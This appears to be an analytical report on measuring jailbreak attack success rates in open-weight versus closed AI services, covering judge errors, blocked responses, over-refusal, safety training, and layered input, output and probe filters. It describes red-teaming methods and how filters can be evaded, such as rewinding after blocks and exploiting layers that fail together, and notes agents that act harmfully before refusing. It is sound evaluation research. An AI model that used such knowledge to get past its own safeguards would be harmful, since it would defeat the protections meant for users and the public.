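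*A Coin Flip for Safety* tested automated judges on harder material. It ran five attacks on four open-weight models, kept the responses that one judge had flagged as harmful, and had people label 6,642 of them. By the study's count, only 1,437 (22%) were harmful. Four other judges did little better than chance on a balanced selection, and their accuracy depended on both the model and the attack. For example, HarmBench's judge was right 45% of the time on Llama 3.1 8B's responses to plain requests and 58% of the time on a larger Gemma model's. Because one judge had already flagged every response as harmful, the near-chance accuracy applies to difficult cases, not to a normal test with many obvious refusals.

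More tries per request give an attack more chances to succeed, but also give the judge more chances to mistake a harmless response for a jailbreak. If a judge wrongly counts 1% of harmless responses as jailbreaks, and its errors are independent, it has a 98% chance of making at least one such error in 392 harmless responses. In one of the study's comparisons, an attack that makes up to 10,000 tries per request had the highest ASR before correction for false positives and the lowest afterwards. If an attack makes more tries on an open-weight model than on a closed one, the open-weight model therefore also has more chances to be wrongly counted as jailbroken.

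Testers can correct for these errors if they know the judge's TPR and FPR on each system. Rearranging the formula gives *a* = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR), which equals 50% for both systems in the table. To estimate the two rates, people need to label a sample of each system's responses that includes enough real successes to measure how many the judge misses. The most robust services produce very few real successes, so FAR.AI's validation revealed little about missed successes on Claude and GPT models.

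### Blocked, empty and unfinished responses

A deployment stack can return an error, a blank response or a partial answer instead of a complete response for the judge to assess. Testers have to decide how to count each of these.

OpenAI's service blocked 93 of Zhu and colleagues' 480 requests before GPT-5.6 Sol could respond. The team was testing whole services, so it counted these as refusals and reported an attack success rate (ASR) of 21.5%. Dropping the blocked requests would raise the figure to 26.6%. Neither figure measures the bare model's ASR on all 480 requests, which could be anywhere from 21.5% (if it would have refused all 93 blocked requests) to 40.8% (if it would have helped with all of them).

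**Empty responses.** A blank response may come from a content filter or a malfunction. *The LALA Benchmark* (2026), which tests literary and linguistic analysis and includes no jailbreaks, recorded 860 failed responses out of 36,227. Mistral's Ministral Reasoning accounted for 757 of them and Claude Fable 5 for 47. According to the logs, a content filter caused all 47 of Fable's failures. In a smaller run, Fable returned six more blanks with no recorded cause. Counting every blank as a refusal in a jailbreak test would make a model that often malfunctioned look safe, while dropping every blank would ignore some of a closed service's real safeguards.

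A limit on response length, or a filter that stops a response partway through, can leave a harmful answer unfinished. A judge that requires complete instructions will then record a failed attack. Length also seems to affect judges directly. Chouldechova and colleagues note that HarmBench's developers measured lower ASRs when models wrote longer responses. Extra text at the end rarely makes harmful instructions harmless, so the judge's error rate may change with length. Two services with different length limits could therefore get different ASRs for the same behaviour.

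**Safe partial answers.** Some models answer a dangerous request with general information but leave out the dangerous details. If Zhu and colleagues had counted general concepts as a success, Claude Sonnet 5's ASR would have risen by two-thirds, from 9.2% to 15.4%, while Qwen 3.7 Max's would have barely changed, from 64.0% to 65.0%. A judge that checks only for refusal phrases can instead undercount successes, because some responses open with a refusal and then give the details anyway.

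*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), a test of how models handle biology questions, sets rules for most of these cases in advance. A response counts as a refusal if the API reports a refusal or a filter block. Otherwise, three language models vote on whether the response contains the specific content requested. General or related information counts as a refusal, while the requested content counts as an answer even if it is incomplete or comes with warnings. If a response is blank, the team scores the model's written reasoning when it can recover it and otherwise records a refusal. A malfunction can still count as a refusal under these rules, but readers can see what each number includes.

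### The system can change between tests

A provider can change a closed model at any time without changing its name, whereas a downloaded copy of a model's weights stays the same until somebody alters it. Marshall and colleagues, most of them at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, measured the effect of such changes with BioTIER, a set of 398 hazardous questions that a model should refuse and 144 harmless ones that it should answer. They asked 52 models each question ten times, without jailbreaks, and repeated the test on four closed models in July 2026.

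| Model | Hazardous questions refused, first run | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% |

Gemini moved from last to second among the four within weeks. The best open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, refused 47.1% of the hazardous questions. It was slightly ahead of Gemini in the first run but 26 points behind by July, though its own score had not changed. None of Gemini's refusals in the first run came from the API, but almost all of them did in July, which suggests that Google had added or tightened a filter.

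Random variation is unlikely to explain changes this large. *SafeStart* (2026), a study of how a cost-saving way of running models affects their safety, reran seven unchanged models as a check. Their rates of harmful compliance changed by at most 2.75 points.

SecureBio now repeats the test regularly. Its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reported that Claude Opus 5.5 answered 37.3% of the harmless questions on 29 October 2026 and 56.7% a week later, while its refusals of hazardous questions stayed near 99%. Over about a month, Grok 4.7's refusals of hazardous questions fell from 88.5% to about 80%. SecureBio traced both changes to blocks at the API. An ASR for a closed service should therefore be reported with its test date, and a comparison is more reliable if the tester runs both systems in the same period.

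An open-weight model's performance can also vary with the company that hosts it. Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1* (2026) compared 103 hosted versions of six open-weight models with reference copies it ran itself, and 24 of the hosted versions were measurably less accurate. Hosts of GLM-5.3 ranged from 67% to 99% of the reference score. One GLM-5.3 host limited responses to 16,384 tokens (word fragments) and scored 7.6% on a science test, against 63.6% for the reference, because the model often ran out of room before answering. Other hosts' versions did less reasoning at the same settings or mishandled calls to outside tools. All 22 hosts of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash matched the reference.

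The index measures accuracy, not safety, so it doesn't show that ASRs differ between hosts, but the same faults could plausibly affect an ASR. A tight length limit could cut off a harmful answer, and less reasoning could change whether the model refuses. A tester who tests an open-weight model through a host should name the host, or run the weights directly.

### Why harmless requests belong in the test

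Since a model can reach an ASR of zero by refusing everything, an ASR needs a rate of over-refusal beside it.

In Marshall and colleagues' first run, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4% of the hazardous questions, the highest share of any model, but answered only 76.3% of the harmless ones, the lowest share. The open-weight gpt-oss-120b refused less than half of the hazardous questions and answered at least 98% of the harmless ones. Claude's refusal rate on hazardous questions was 49 points higher, but part of that gap comes from a greater tendency to refuse in general. Many of the harmless questions were deliberately written to be close to dangerous subjects, so Claude's lower score on them mostly reflects errors near the boundary, not a refusal to discuss ordinary biology.

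Greater safety doesn't always reduce helpfulness this much. Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals of hazardous questions rose by 28 points between runs, while its answers to harmless ones changed by no more than about two. Claude Opus 5.5 improved on harmless questions instead. The service answered about 50% more of them on 5 November than on 29 October, but a test that used only hazardous questions would have found almost no difference between the two dates.

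*EnigmaForge* (2026), a benchmark of logic puzzles hidden in stories, reports an extreme case in which a content filter blocked Claude Fable 5.1 on 585 of 600 attempts. On the 14 that got through, the model scored between 0.91 and 1.00, so it could solve the puzzles. In a jailbreak test that used similar stories to disguise harmful requests, this filter would have produced a very low ASR, and the result would not have shown that the filter also blocked harmless stories.

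A fair comparison would require adjusting both systems until they answer the same share of harmless requests, say 95%, and then comparing their ASRs. Outsiders can't adjust a closed provider's filters, but they can publish each system's ASR alongside the share of harmless requests it answers, both measured through the same stack at the same time. The harmless requests should also resemble the attacks in format. In the puzzle benchmark, Claude Opus 5 refused all 120 puzzles in a formal format but accepted some written as prose, so a set of plainly worded harmless questions could miss much of the over-refusal.

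## How much of the gap comes from the training of the model itself?

Training can create a larger gap than the 21 and 27 percentage points that published tests have found between the closed and open-weight averages. In one test, an open-weight Llama model that DeepSeek had trained further on reasoning examples had an attack success rate (ASR) of 58.6%, compared with 7.9% for one of Meta's own versions. Showing that training accounts for the lower rates of closed models is much harder, because outsiders can rarely test those models separately from the service around them.

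### How developers train a model to refuse

Developers usually combine several methods to train a model to refuse. In one of these, preference training, people or another model compare responses to the same request, and the training makes the preferred response more likely. If the raters consistently prefer a refusal over bomb-making instructions, the model learns to refuse requests of that kind.

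Developers can also train a model to reason about written safety rules before it answers. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (Li, Zhen and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the reasoning of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b after a request for a fake review that would damage a business. The model classed the request as defamation, reasoned that OpenAI's policy disallows it, and refused.

Adversarial training adds jailbreaks paired with refusals to the training examples, so the model learns to refuse disguised requests as well as plain ones. According to *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025), Meta appears to have trained Llama 3 8B this way.

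A model can learn to refuse plain requests and still comply with disguised ones. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports separate evaluations of disallowed content and jailbreaks. In FAR.AI's May 2026 test, DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused every harmful request that the testers made directly, but each of three jailbreaks succeeded at least 99.6% of the time.

### What a test of a service shows about the weights

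A successful jailbreak is better evidence about a model's weights than a failed one. If a service returns harmful help, its model must have written it, whatever filters were running. If the attack fails, the model may have refused, or a filter may have blocked an answer the model would otherwise have given. The attack success rate measured on a filtered service is therefore a minimum for the same model without filters under the same attacks.

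This makes the DeepSeek result informative even though FAR.AI used the company's official API and not a private copy of the weights. The model complied almost every time, and any filters on the API failed to prevent it. According to *Security Stress Test*, the most successful of the three jailbreaks took about 15 minutes and required only the ability to send a message. It was the public jailbreak made for the model's predecessor, so DeepSeek could have trained the new model to resist it, but either did not try or did not succeed. The jailbroken model also kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding, so the attack did not gain compliance by lowering quality.

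The result shows weak training in one open-weight model, but not that closed models are better trained. To show that, a tester would need to meet the conditions for a fair comparison described earlier and choose models of similar capability. The tester would also need to know which layer stopped each attack, or run the closed model without filters, which normally only its provider can do. Outsiders sometimes get a clue from the form of the response. When Li and colleagues attacked several commercial services, Grok 4.1 Fast returned error messages from a separate safety mechanism, while OpenAI's and Anthropic's models mostly wrote refusals. A written refusal suggests that the model's training stopped the attack, although a service can also return a standard refusal when a filter blocks a request.

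### OpenAI's open and closed models in one test

*DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared an open-weight OpenAI model with closed ones from the same company. It tested agents, which are models connected to tools such as email, files and payment systems by software called a harness. In the part of the test that resembles jailbreaking, the user was the attacker and tried to get the agent to carry out 1,878 harmful tasks across 14 areas of work. A program then checked the simulated environment to see whether the agent had achieved the harmful goal, such as weakening the permissions on someone's files.

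On the filesystem tasks, gpt-oss-120b had an attack success rate of 70.0%. The team's own figures contradict its conclusions that the model's safety was substantially weaker than that of every closed model, including GPT-5.2 in the same harness, and that safety training explained the difference.

| Model | Harness | Ordinary tasks completed | ASR, all areas | ASR, filesystem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
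| gpt-oss-120b (open) | OpenAI Agents SDK | 36.2% | 46.5% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI Agents SDK | 80.5% | 58.8% | 83.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI Agents SDK | 85.3% | 51.0% | 84.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenClaw | 78.5% | 38.6% | 33.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenClaw | 86.3% | 28.9% | 24.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (open) | OpenClaw | 83.3% | 59.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google ADK | 87.0% | 47.9% | 73.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Code | 80.8% | 26.9% | 22.6% |

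In the same harness, both closed OpenAI models had higher attack success rates than gpt-oss-120b, on the filesystem tasks and overall. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate was much lower, but it comes from a different developer and ran in a different harness.

In describing its settings, the team names the model and harness for each agent but doesn't mention provider filters. This omission matters less than usual for the comparison between gpt-oss-120b and GPT-5.2. Filters on OpenAI's API could only have lowered GPT-5.2's ASR, so without them it would have been at least 58.8%. Accounting for filters therefore can't support the claim that GPT-5.2's weights resisted these attacks better.

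The figures don't show that gpt-oss-120b has better safety training either, because two other differences probably lowered its ASR. One is that it completed only 36.2% of ordinary tasks, and an agent that often fails at those will also fail at some of the harmful tasks it attempts. Chen and colleagues say such failures were common. There is no simple way to correct for them. Dividing the ASR by the share of ordinary tasks completed would give gpt-oss-120b a rate above 100%, because the harmful tasks generally took fewer steps than the ordinary ones.

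The second difference is that the team refined the attacks against a stand-in agent, such as one running GPT-5.1, and then replayed them on every other agent. Attacks that work on GPT-5.1 may transfer better to the closely related GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 than to gpt-oss-120b.

OpenAI developed both gpt-oss-120b, published in August 2025, and GPT-5.2, but the two models differ in age and capability as well as in safety training. The results of comparing models from the same developer also depend on the test. In the poetry study, the comparison between gpt-oss-120b and GPT-5 gave different results on the two sets of prompts.

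The harness mattered more than the choice between GPT-5.2 and gpt-oss-120b. Moving GPT-5.2 from OpenAI's harness to OpenClaw cut its overall ASR by 20 points, while the two models differed by 12 points. The team suggests this is because OpenAI's harness tends to send several tool calls at once, and agents running in it often carried out a harmful action and refused afterwards. OpenClaw makes the calls one at a time, which gives the model a chance to refuse before doing harm.

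### Open-weight models tested alike

Comparing open-weight models with each other removes the uncertainty about filters. Li and colleagues at Huawei ran 32 of them on their own machines, using each developer's suggested settings. The models came from 13 families and had 3 billion to 235 billion parameters. The tests used about 22,000 harmful prompts from five public collections, some disguised with one of 56 jailbreak techniques. A safety classifier from Alibaba's Qwen team judged each response nine times, and the majority verdict counted.

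OpenAI's gpt-oss, Alibaba's Qwen3-Next and Google's Gemma 3 were the most robust families. The weakest were Mistral's v0.3, ByteDance's Seed-OSS and models that DeepSeek trained to imitate its R1 reasoning model. This ranking uses each model's worst result, which can come from an attack that requires control over how the answer begins.

The models also differ widely under attacks that need only the user's prompt. In the team's published results for nine reasoning models on SorryBench, a collection of harmful requests, the attack success rate ranged from 2.0% for a Qwen3 model released in July 2025 to 22.5% for the older Qwen3-32B. The team counted a response as harmful if either the written reasoning or the final answer was unsafe. It found that the classifier sometimes flagged reasoning that only discussed a harmful request before refusing it. Counting only final answers narrows the range,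 but it still runs from 1.6% to 14.1%.

None of these models ran behind a provider's filters, so filters can't explain the differences. Size doesn't explain them well either, because the team found no consistent relationship between parameter count and ASR, and in most families the larger models were more vulnerable.

Comparisons between closely related models give more direct evidence of the effect of training. The July 2025 model with an ASR of 2.0% is an updated version of a model Alibaba released in April. Both have 30 billion parameters, but the April version had an ASR of 16.8% in the same test.

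Training for other purposes can also weaken refusals. DeepSeek trained Meta's Llama 3.3 70B further on reasoning examples from R1, a process called distillation. Li and colleagues compared the result with Llama 3.1 70B, an earlier version of Meta's model. On the AdvBench collection, under an attack that added text to the user's prompt, the ASR was 58.6% for the distilled model and 7.9% for Llama 3.1. Differences between Meta's two versions may account for some of that gap. Distilled models don't always have a higher ASR, though. On SorryBench, DeepSeek's distilled version of the small Qwen3-8B had an ASR of 9.0%, compared with 16.1% for Alibaba's own version.

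Open-weight models from OpenAI and Google did well in this test, so publishing the weights doesn't determine how well a developer has trained a model to refuse. An average for "open models" depends heavily on which ones the tester includes.

### When the target is more capable than the attacker

A closed model can also have a lower ASR because it is generally more capable. A more capable model may be better at applying the safety rules it has learned and at working out what a user really wants, so the same safety training could protect it better. It is also harder for a weaker attacker to mislead.

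Panfilov and colleagues measured this effect by having language models attack one another. They removed the refusals from 22 open-weight models so that these could be used as attackers, then tested them against 29 targets, some of them closed, in more than 600 pairs. Each attacker had up to 25 tries at each of 50 harmful requests and, in most of the methods, revised its prompts after seeing the target's replies. The team measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam covering subjects from physics to law.

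For most targets, the ASR followed an S-shaped curve. If *a* is the attacker's exam score and *t* is the target's, both as fractions between 0 and 1, the curve is

logit(ASR) = *k* × [logit(*a*) − logit(*t*)] + *b*, where logit(*p*) = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)).

The term in square brackets is the capability gap. The slope *k* sets how quickly success rises with the gap, and *b* sets the ASR when attacker and target have the same score. The median values across targets were *k* = 1.73 and *b* = −0.79, excluding four early Llama models that did not fit the pattern.

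The curve can be used to compare two hypothetical targets that differ only in capability, with scores of 0.62 and 0.85. The study's strongest attacker scored about 0.62, and the team used 0.898 to represent a human expert.

| Attacker's score | ASR on a target scoring 0.62 | ASR on a target scoring 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.62 | 31% | 5% |
| 0.898 | 89% | 49% |

If the weaker target were open-weight and the stronger one closed, a tester would find a gap of 26 or 40 points even if their safety training differed no more than is typical for models of their ability. Against the human expert, even targets with capability scores as close as 0.84 and 0.88 would have ASRs of about 53% and 38%.

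The target scoring 0.85 looks robust against the weaker attacker, but the stronger one jailbreaks it about half the time, even though the target's weights are the same in both cases. A benchmark that keeps using an old attacker model will therefore make new, highly capable models look better trained than they are.

The curve for Qwen2.5, an open-weight family, also closely matched the ASRs of closed reasoning models from Google and OpenAI. For these attacks, closed models had little or no advantage after accounting for capability. The team tested the closed models through APIs, where any filters would have lowered their ASRs, so the models alone may have had higher ASRs than the curve predicts. The evidence is limited because every closed model was more capable than every attacker. ASRs are low in that range, which makes it hard to tell a well-trained model from an average one.

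The relationship is a correlation, and developers of the most capable models may also spend the most on safety training. The team wanted to measure that spending directly, but companies rarely disclose it. The curve also may not apply to fixed attacks. Chen and colleagues replayed the same attacks on every agent and found that robustness was mostly unrelated to success on ordinary tasks.

Training can move a model far from the curve. The three Llama 2 models and Llama 3 8B were much more robust to jailbreaks than their exam scores would predict. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that this comes from Llama 2's tendency to refuse too much and from adversarial training in Llama 3 8B. Later Llama models followed the usual pattern.

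Llama 2 can also be compared with Vicuna, a chatbot that academic researchers built from Llama weights with minimal safety training. The two had similar exam scores at each of two sizes (0.21 and 0.22 for the smaller pair, 0.26 and 0.27 for the larger), but in Zhou and colleagues' tests, the Llama 2 models' ASRs were more than 30 points lower. Capability, size and filters can't explain a difference this large between such similar models, so training is the likely cause. Some of Llama 2's advantage may come from over-refusal, which is also a product of training.

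### What remains for training to explain

In Chen and colleagues' data, the comparison between models run in the OpenClaw harness best isolates a difference between open and closed models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's attack success rate was 21 points higher than GPT-5.2's and 31 points higher than GPT-5.5's. All three models completed 78% to 87% of ordinary tasks, so an inability to finish the work doesn't explain the difference. The attacks had been refined against an OpenAI model, which, if anything, should have made them more effective against GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5.

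Those 21 to 31 points could still come partly from OpenAI's filters or from a difference in general capability. CAISI (2026) estimated in April that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the most capable models. Filters seem less likely to explain most of the gap, because many of the harmful tasks, such as copying customer records or changing file permissions, look like ordinary office work, and a filter for dangerous text would have little to detect. Training probably accounts for the largest part of the difference between these models, but the data aren't enough to determine its exact share.

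There is similar evidence for Anthropic's models. On the filesystem tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 had an ASR of 26.2% in Claude Code and 24.2% in OpenClaw, while GPT-5.2's ASR changed by 50 points between harnesses. Claude's resistance depended little on the harness, which leaves its training and any filters Anthropic ran on its API in both cases as possible explanations.

These results suggest that some developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, do better safety training than DeepSeek, but not that closed models are better trained in general. OpenAI's open-weight model had a lower attack success rate than the company's closed GPT-5.2 in the same harness, and a slightly lower one than Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro. A tester who finds a 30-point gap between an open-weight model and a closed service can't say how much of it comes from training without first accounting for capability and filters.

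## How much of the gap comes from filters around the model?

Filters can produce a much larger gap than published tests have found, but only for the harms they cover. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) put filters around an unchanged Claude model, and the attack success rate (ASR) of jailbreaks seeking help with chemical weapons fell from 86% to less than 5%. A service with filters like these would look far safer than the same model without them. It is less clear how much filters contribute to the published gaps, because those tests often cover many kinds of harm and the testers rarely know which filters were running.

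### What each filter checks, and when

If an input classifier scores a prompt above a threshold, the service refuses or returns an error, and the user gets no answer.

An output classifier reads the model's answer. Chat services usually display an answer while the model is still writing it, so a filter that waited for the end would act too late. Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic trained their output classifier to predict after every token whether the complete answer will be harmful. When the prediction crosses a threshold, the service cuts the answer off, leaving the user with only part of it. In one test, a software error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer, which at first looked like a universal jailbreak.

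Some answers are recognisably harmful only when read alongside the request. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), also from Anthropic, therefore introduces an exchange classifier. It checks the prompt first, then checks the answer together with the prompt as the model writes it.

A probe reads the main model's activations instead of any text. It multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1:

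score = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

Here *h* is the list of activations at the current token, *w* and *b* are numbers learned in training, and σ is the function that squeezes the total into that range. Cunningham and colleagues averaged over 16 tokens during training so that one odd word would not trigger the probe. The main model has already computed the activations, so the probe adds almost no computation. In the team's example, it needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. Users don't normally notice the probe. In Anthropic's system, it passes suspicious exchanges, about 5.5% of traffic, to a full classifier, and the service blocks an exchange if the combined score is too high.

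Anthropic trains these filters from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, so whoever writes the list decides which harms the filters cover. A language model uses the list to generate example requests and answers, and the filters learn from these examples to tell permitted content from forbidden content.

Timing matters more when the model is an agent that can use tools. In 29.5% of cases in Arena's test of open-weight agents, the agent refused only after it had taken an action, according to 凤凰网科技. That test didn't involve filters, but a filter that checked only an agent's final message would also act too late to stop earlier actions.

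### How the layers combine

McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026), in *STACK*, describe a filtered service as a simple rule. The service returns the model's answer only if the input filter's score for the prompt and the output filter's score for the answer are both below their thresholds. Otherwise it returns nothing. A successful attack therefore needs three things to happen: the prompt passes the input filter (*I*), the model gives harmful help (*M*), and the answer passes the output filter (*O*). The probability of all three is

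P(success) = P(*I*) × P(*M* | *I*) × P(*O* | *I* and *M*),

where the vertical bar means "given that". Suppose a tester sends 1,000 attacks. If 100 pass the input filter, the model helps with 50 of those, and 20 of the 50 answers pass the output filter, the formula gives 100/1,000 × 50/100 × 20/50. The intermediate numbers cancel, leaving 20/1,000, or 2%.

Each rate in the formula applies only to the attacks that got past the previous layer. Measuring each layer separately is often easier: run the input filter on all the prompts, the bare model on all the prompts, and the output filter on all the bare model's harmful answers. Multiplying those three rates is correct if the layers fail independently, but can be badly wrong if they tend to fail on the same attacks.

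The table shows three invented cases. In each, separate tests on the same 1,000 attacks would show that the input filter passes 10%, the bare model helps with 30%, and the output filter passes 10% of the harmful answers. Multiplying these rates gives 0.3%.

| Out of 1,000 attacks | Layers fail independently | Layers fail on the same attacks | Layers fail on different attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the input filter | 100 | 100 | 100 |
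| Then get harmful help from the model | 30 | 50 | 10 |
| Then pass the output filter | 3 | 20 | 1 |
| ASR of the stack | 0.3% | 2.0% | 0.1% |

In the middle case, the stack's real attack success rate is nearly seven times the estimate. Given only the three separate rates, the stack's rate could be anywhere from 0% to 3%.

There is evidence that real filters share weaknesses. Cunningham and colleagues compared how two text classifiers and a probe ranked the same jailbreak attempts. The two text classifiers ranked them more alike than a text classifier and the probe did. Combining the two text classifiers reduced the ASR only modestly, while combining a text classifier with the probe reduced it much more. On its own, the probe was nearly as good as the better text classifier, and it was more useful as a second layer because its errors were more independent of the first layer's.

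Layers can also fail on different attacks, because a prompt that gets past a filter may make the model's answer worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested two such attacks on Claude Opus 4 with a difficult science exam. The model's score fell from 74% to 49% with one attack and to 32% with the other. An attacker using either one would get past the filters more often but receive less reliable help.

### The same model with and without filters

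Sharma and colleagues' main comparison tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet with and without filters trained to block information about chemical weapons. The test set contained 5,681 jailbreak attempts, all aimed at ten questions and built with techniques absent from the filters' training data. The team kept only prompts that worked on a model with no safety training. Claude's own training stopped 14% of them, and adding the filters raised this to more than 95%. The filters increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations, though by more on questions about chemistry, and increased the computation needed to generate answers by 23.7%.

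An earlier experiment in the same study added one layer at a time. Anthropic had invited 405 people to attack a filtered version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and about 183 actively took part. The team later replayed a random tenth of their prompts on four versions of the system.

| Version of the system | ASR |
|---|---|
| No safety training, no filters | about 16% |
| Safety training only | about 14% |
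| Safety training and input filter | 2% |
| Safety training, input filter and output filter | 0.5% |

These figures give the conditional rates for the formula, with the model's step first. The trained model helped with about 14% of the attacks, the input filter let through about one in seven of those, and the output filter let through a quarter of what remained. Multiplying the three rates gives 0.5%.

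In this sample, safety training lowered the ASR by two points and the filters lowered it by more than 13, but the two-point figure probably understates the effect of training. The participants were trying to get past filters, and they often reworded a question until it meant something more innocent, so there was less reason to refuse it. Sharma and colleagues think the rewording also explains why even the model without safety training had an ASR of only 16%.

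Filters lowered the ASR by about 13 percentage points in one of the two experiments and by more than 81 in the other. As a share of the attacks that worked on the trained model, the reductions were much closer, at about 96% and at least 94%. A gap in percentage points therefore depends heavily on how many of the chosen attacks would have worked without filters.

The filters the participants attacked were too strict for a real product, because they would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website. An improved version refused about 1.7% and had a lower attack success rate on the same prompts, but nobody had designed those prompts to beat it.

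Cunningham and colleagues tried to make such filters use less compute. They paid people to attack four filter systems and counted "high-risk" jailbreaks, which got the model to answer more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| Filter system | Computing cost, relative to the 2025 design | Ordinary requests refused | High-risk jailbreaks found |
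|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design: input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Two exchange classifiers, the cheaper one first | 27.8% | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Probe first, then exchange classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

The last system saves a lot of compute, but the evidence that it is harder to break than the 2025 design is weaker. If the two were equally easy to break, we would expect attackers to find about 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks in 198,000 attempts, with a roughly 12% chance of finding one or none. The systems also guarded different versions of Claude, from Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4.5, and the comparison includes no result for an unfiltered model. The comparison shows that filters can take little compute and rarely bother ordinary users, but it can't be used to calculate how much they lower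 the ASR.

By 2026 Anthropic had extended this approach to hacking. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 describes an automated attacker that had up to 400 turns to get a model to complete a short hacking task and could rewind the conversation whenever a filter blocked it. The attacker completed 73% of the tasks with Claude Opus 4.7 and 57% with Opus 4.8, both with their standard safeguards, but only 5% with Fable 5. Anthropic chose tasks that even older models could usually do, so a lack of ability doesn't explain Fable's low rate. The models' training differs, but the new filters probably account for most of the drop.

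Filters this strong can still fail against people who adapt to them. One outside tester found that Fable 5 didn't comply with any single-message hacking requests, with or without any of 30 public jailbreaks, so a test that only replayed public jailbreaks would have given it an ASR of zero. But within a few hours, testers at the UK AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak that got answers to such requests. After about two more days, they could sometimes get the model through several steps of an attack, though not reliably through a whole one.

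A provider can also add a filter for a particular jailbreak after release. US export controls prompted by a jailbreak took Fable 5 offline in June 2026, and Anthropic restored it with a new classifier. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reported that the classifier blocks that jailbreak in more than 99% of cases. A tester who replayed it would learn very little about how the service handles a new one.

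### Filters around open-weight models

Anyone can put filters around an open-weight model, and McKenzie and colleagues did so with Alibaba's Qwen3-14B. They tested six safety classifiers, each in its own pipeline with an input filter and an output filter. For a fair comparison, they set each pipeline's thresholds so that it refused 15% of harmless requests. They then ran three existing attacks that don't adapt to the target.

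The best classifier was Google's general-purpose Gemma 2, prompted with instructions and a few examples. It cut the ASR to 0% on ClearHarm, a set of requests for help with catastrophic harm that have no innocent use. Gemma 2 has 9 billion parameters, fewer than the model it was guarding, and nobody had trained it for this task. It still did better than ShieldGemma, a safety classifier that Google built from the same model. Many of the other pipelines performed very poorly, so knowing that a service has filters isn't enough to tell how much protection they provide.

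The result has two limits. A 15% refusal rate on harmless requests is far too high for most products, as the team acknowledges, and about 40 times the increase that Sharma and colleagues measured. Attacks aimed at the whole pipeline also succeeded much more often, on 71% of the ClearHarm requests.

MLCommons offers a broader but less precise comparison. Mistral Large and Ministral 8B each rose from "Fair" to "Good" when the testers added output moderation. A "Fair" system gives between 1.5 and 3 times as many harmful responses as a reference system built from two of the safest small open-weight models, and a "Good" system gives between 0.5 and 1.5 times as many. Moderation could therefore have removed anywhere from almost none to five-sixths of the harmful responses.

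These prompts covered 12 kinds of hazard, including hate speech, defamation and privacy, so filters can be useful for more than weapons and hacking. In the same results, Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight model without added moderation, earned "Very Good", the same grade as two Claude models and one grade above GPT-4o.

### When a different model answers

A filter can send a flagged request to another model instead of ending the conversation. When Claude Fable 5 launched in June 2026, flagged requests went to the weaker Opus 4.8, a process Anthropic calls fallback.

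When the filters flag a request to Fable, Anthropic's apps automatically send it to Opus and show a notice saying which model answered. The API blocks the request by default and returns a reason, though developers can turn on fallback. Suppose a tester sends 100 hacking requests and the filters flag 90. Fable helps with four of the other ten, and Opus would help with 18 of the 90. The attack success rate is then 4% on the API's default setting and 22% in the app, where 18 of the 22 successes come from Opus.

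One flag can change which model answers the rest of a conversation. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the conversation stays on Opus after a switch unless the user changes it back. If a ten-message jailbreak triggers a filter on its second message, Opus may answer the remaining eight. The filters also check files, search results and stored memory, so a document the tester supplies could cause the switch.

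Fallback lowers what an attacker can get even when Opus complies. On ExploitBench, which measures progress towards a working software exploit, the unfiltered model reached 78% of the milestones and Opus 4.8 reached 40%. Anthropic didn't report Fable 5's hacking scores because they would have been nearly identical to Opus 4.8's.

The mix of models answering the questions also changes over time. At launch, Fable 5 handed almost all biology questions to another model. On 7 August 2026, Anthropic announced a narrower filter that cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its tests (*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). By then, flagged biology questions were going to Opus 5 instead of Opus 4.8. Fallback now also applies to Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, so testing a less powerful Claude model doesn't avoid the problem.

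Anthropic labels which model wrote each answer, so testers can record this and publish separate counts for answers from the named model, answers from the fallback model, and blocks. An overall ASR still describes what a user of the service could obtain, but tables shouldn't list it as the ASR of Fable 5's weights.

### Does the gap shrink outside the filtered domains?

Providers usually aim their strongest filters at a few domains. According to Anthropic, the new filters Fable 5 launched with covered hacking, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities. They didn't cover fraud, harassment or self-harm. If filters cause the gap between open and closed models, the gap should be wide in the covered domains and much narrower elsewhere.

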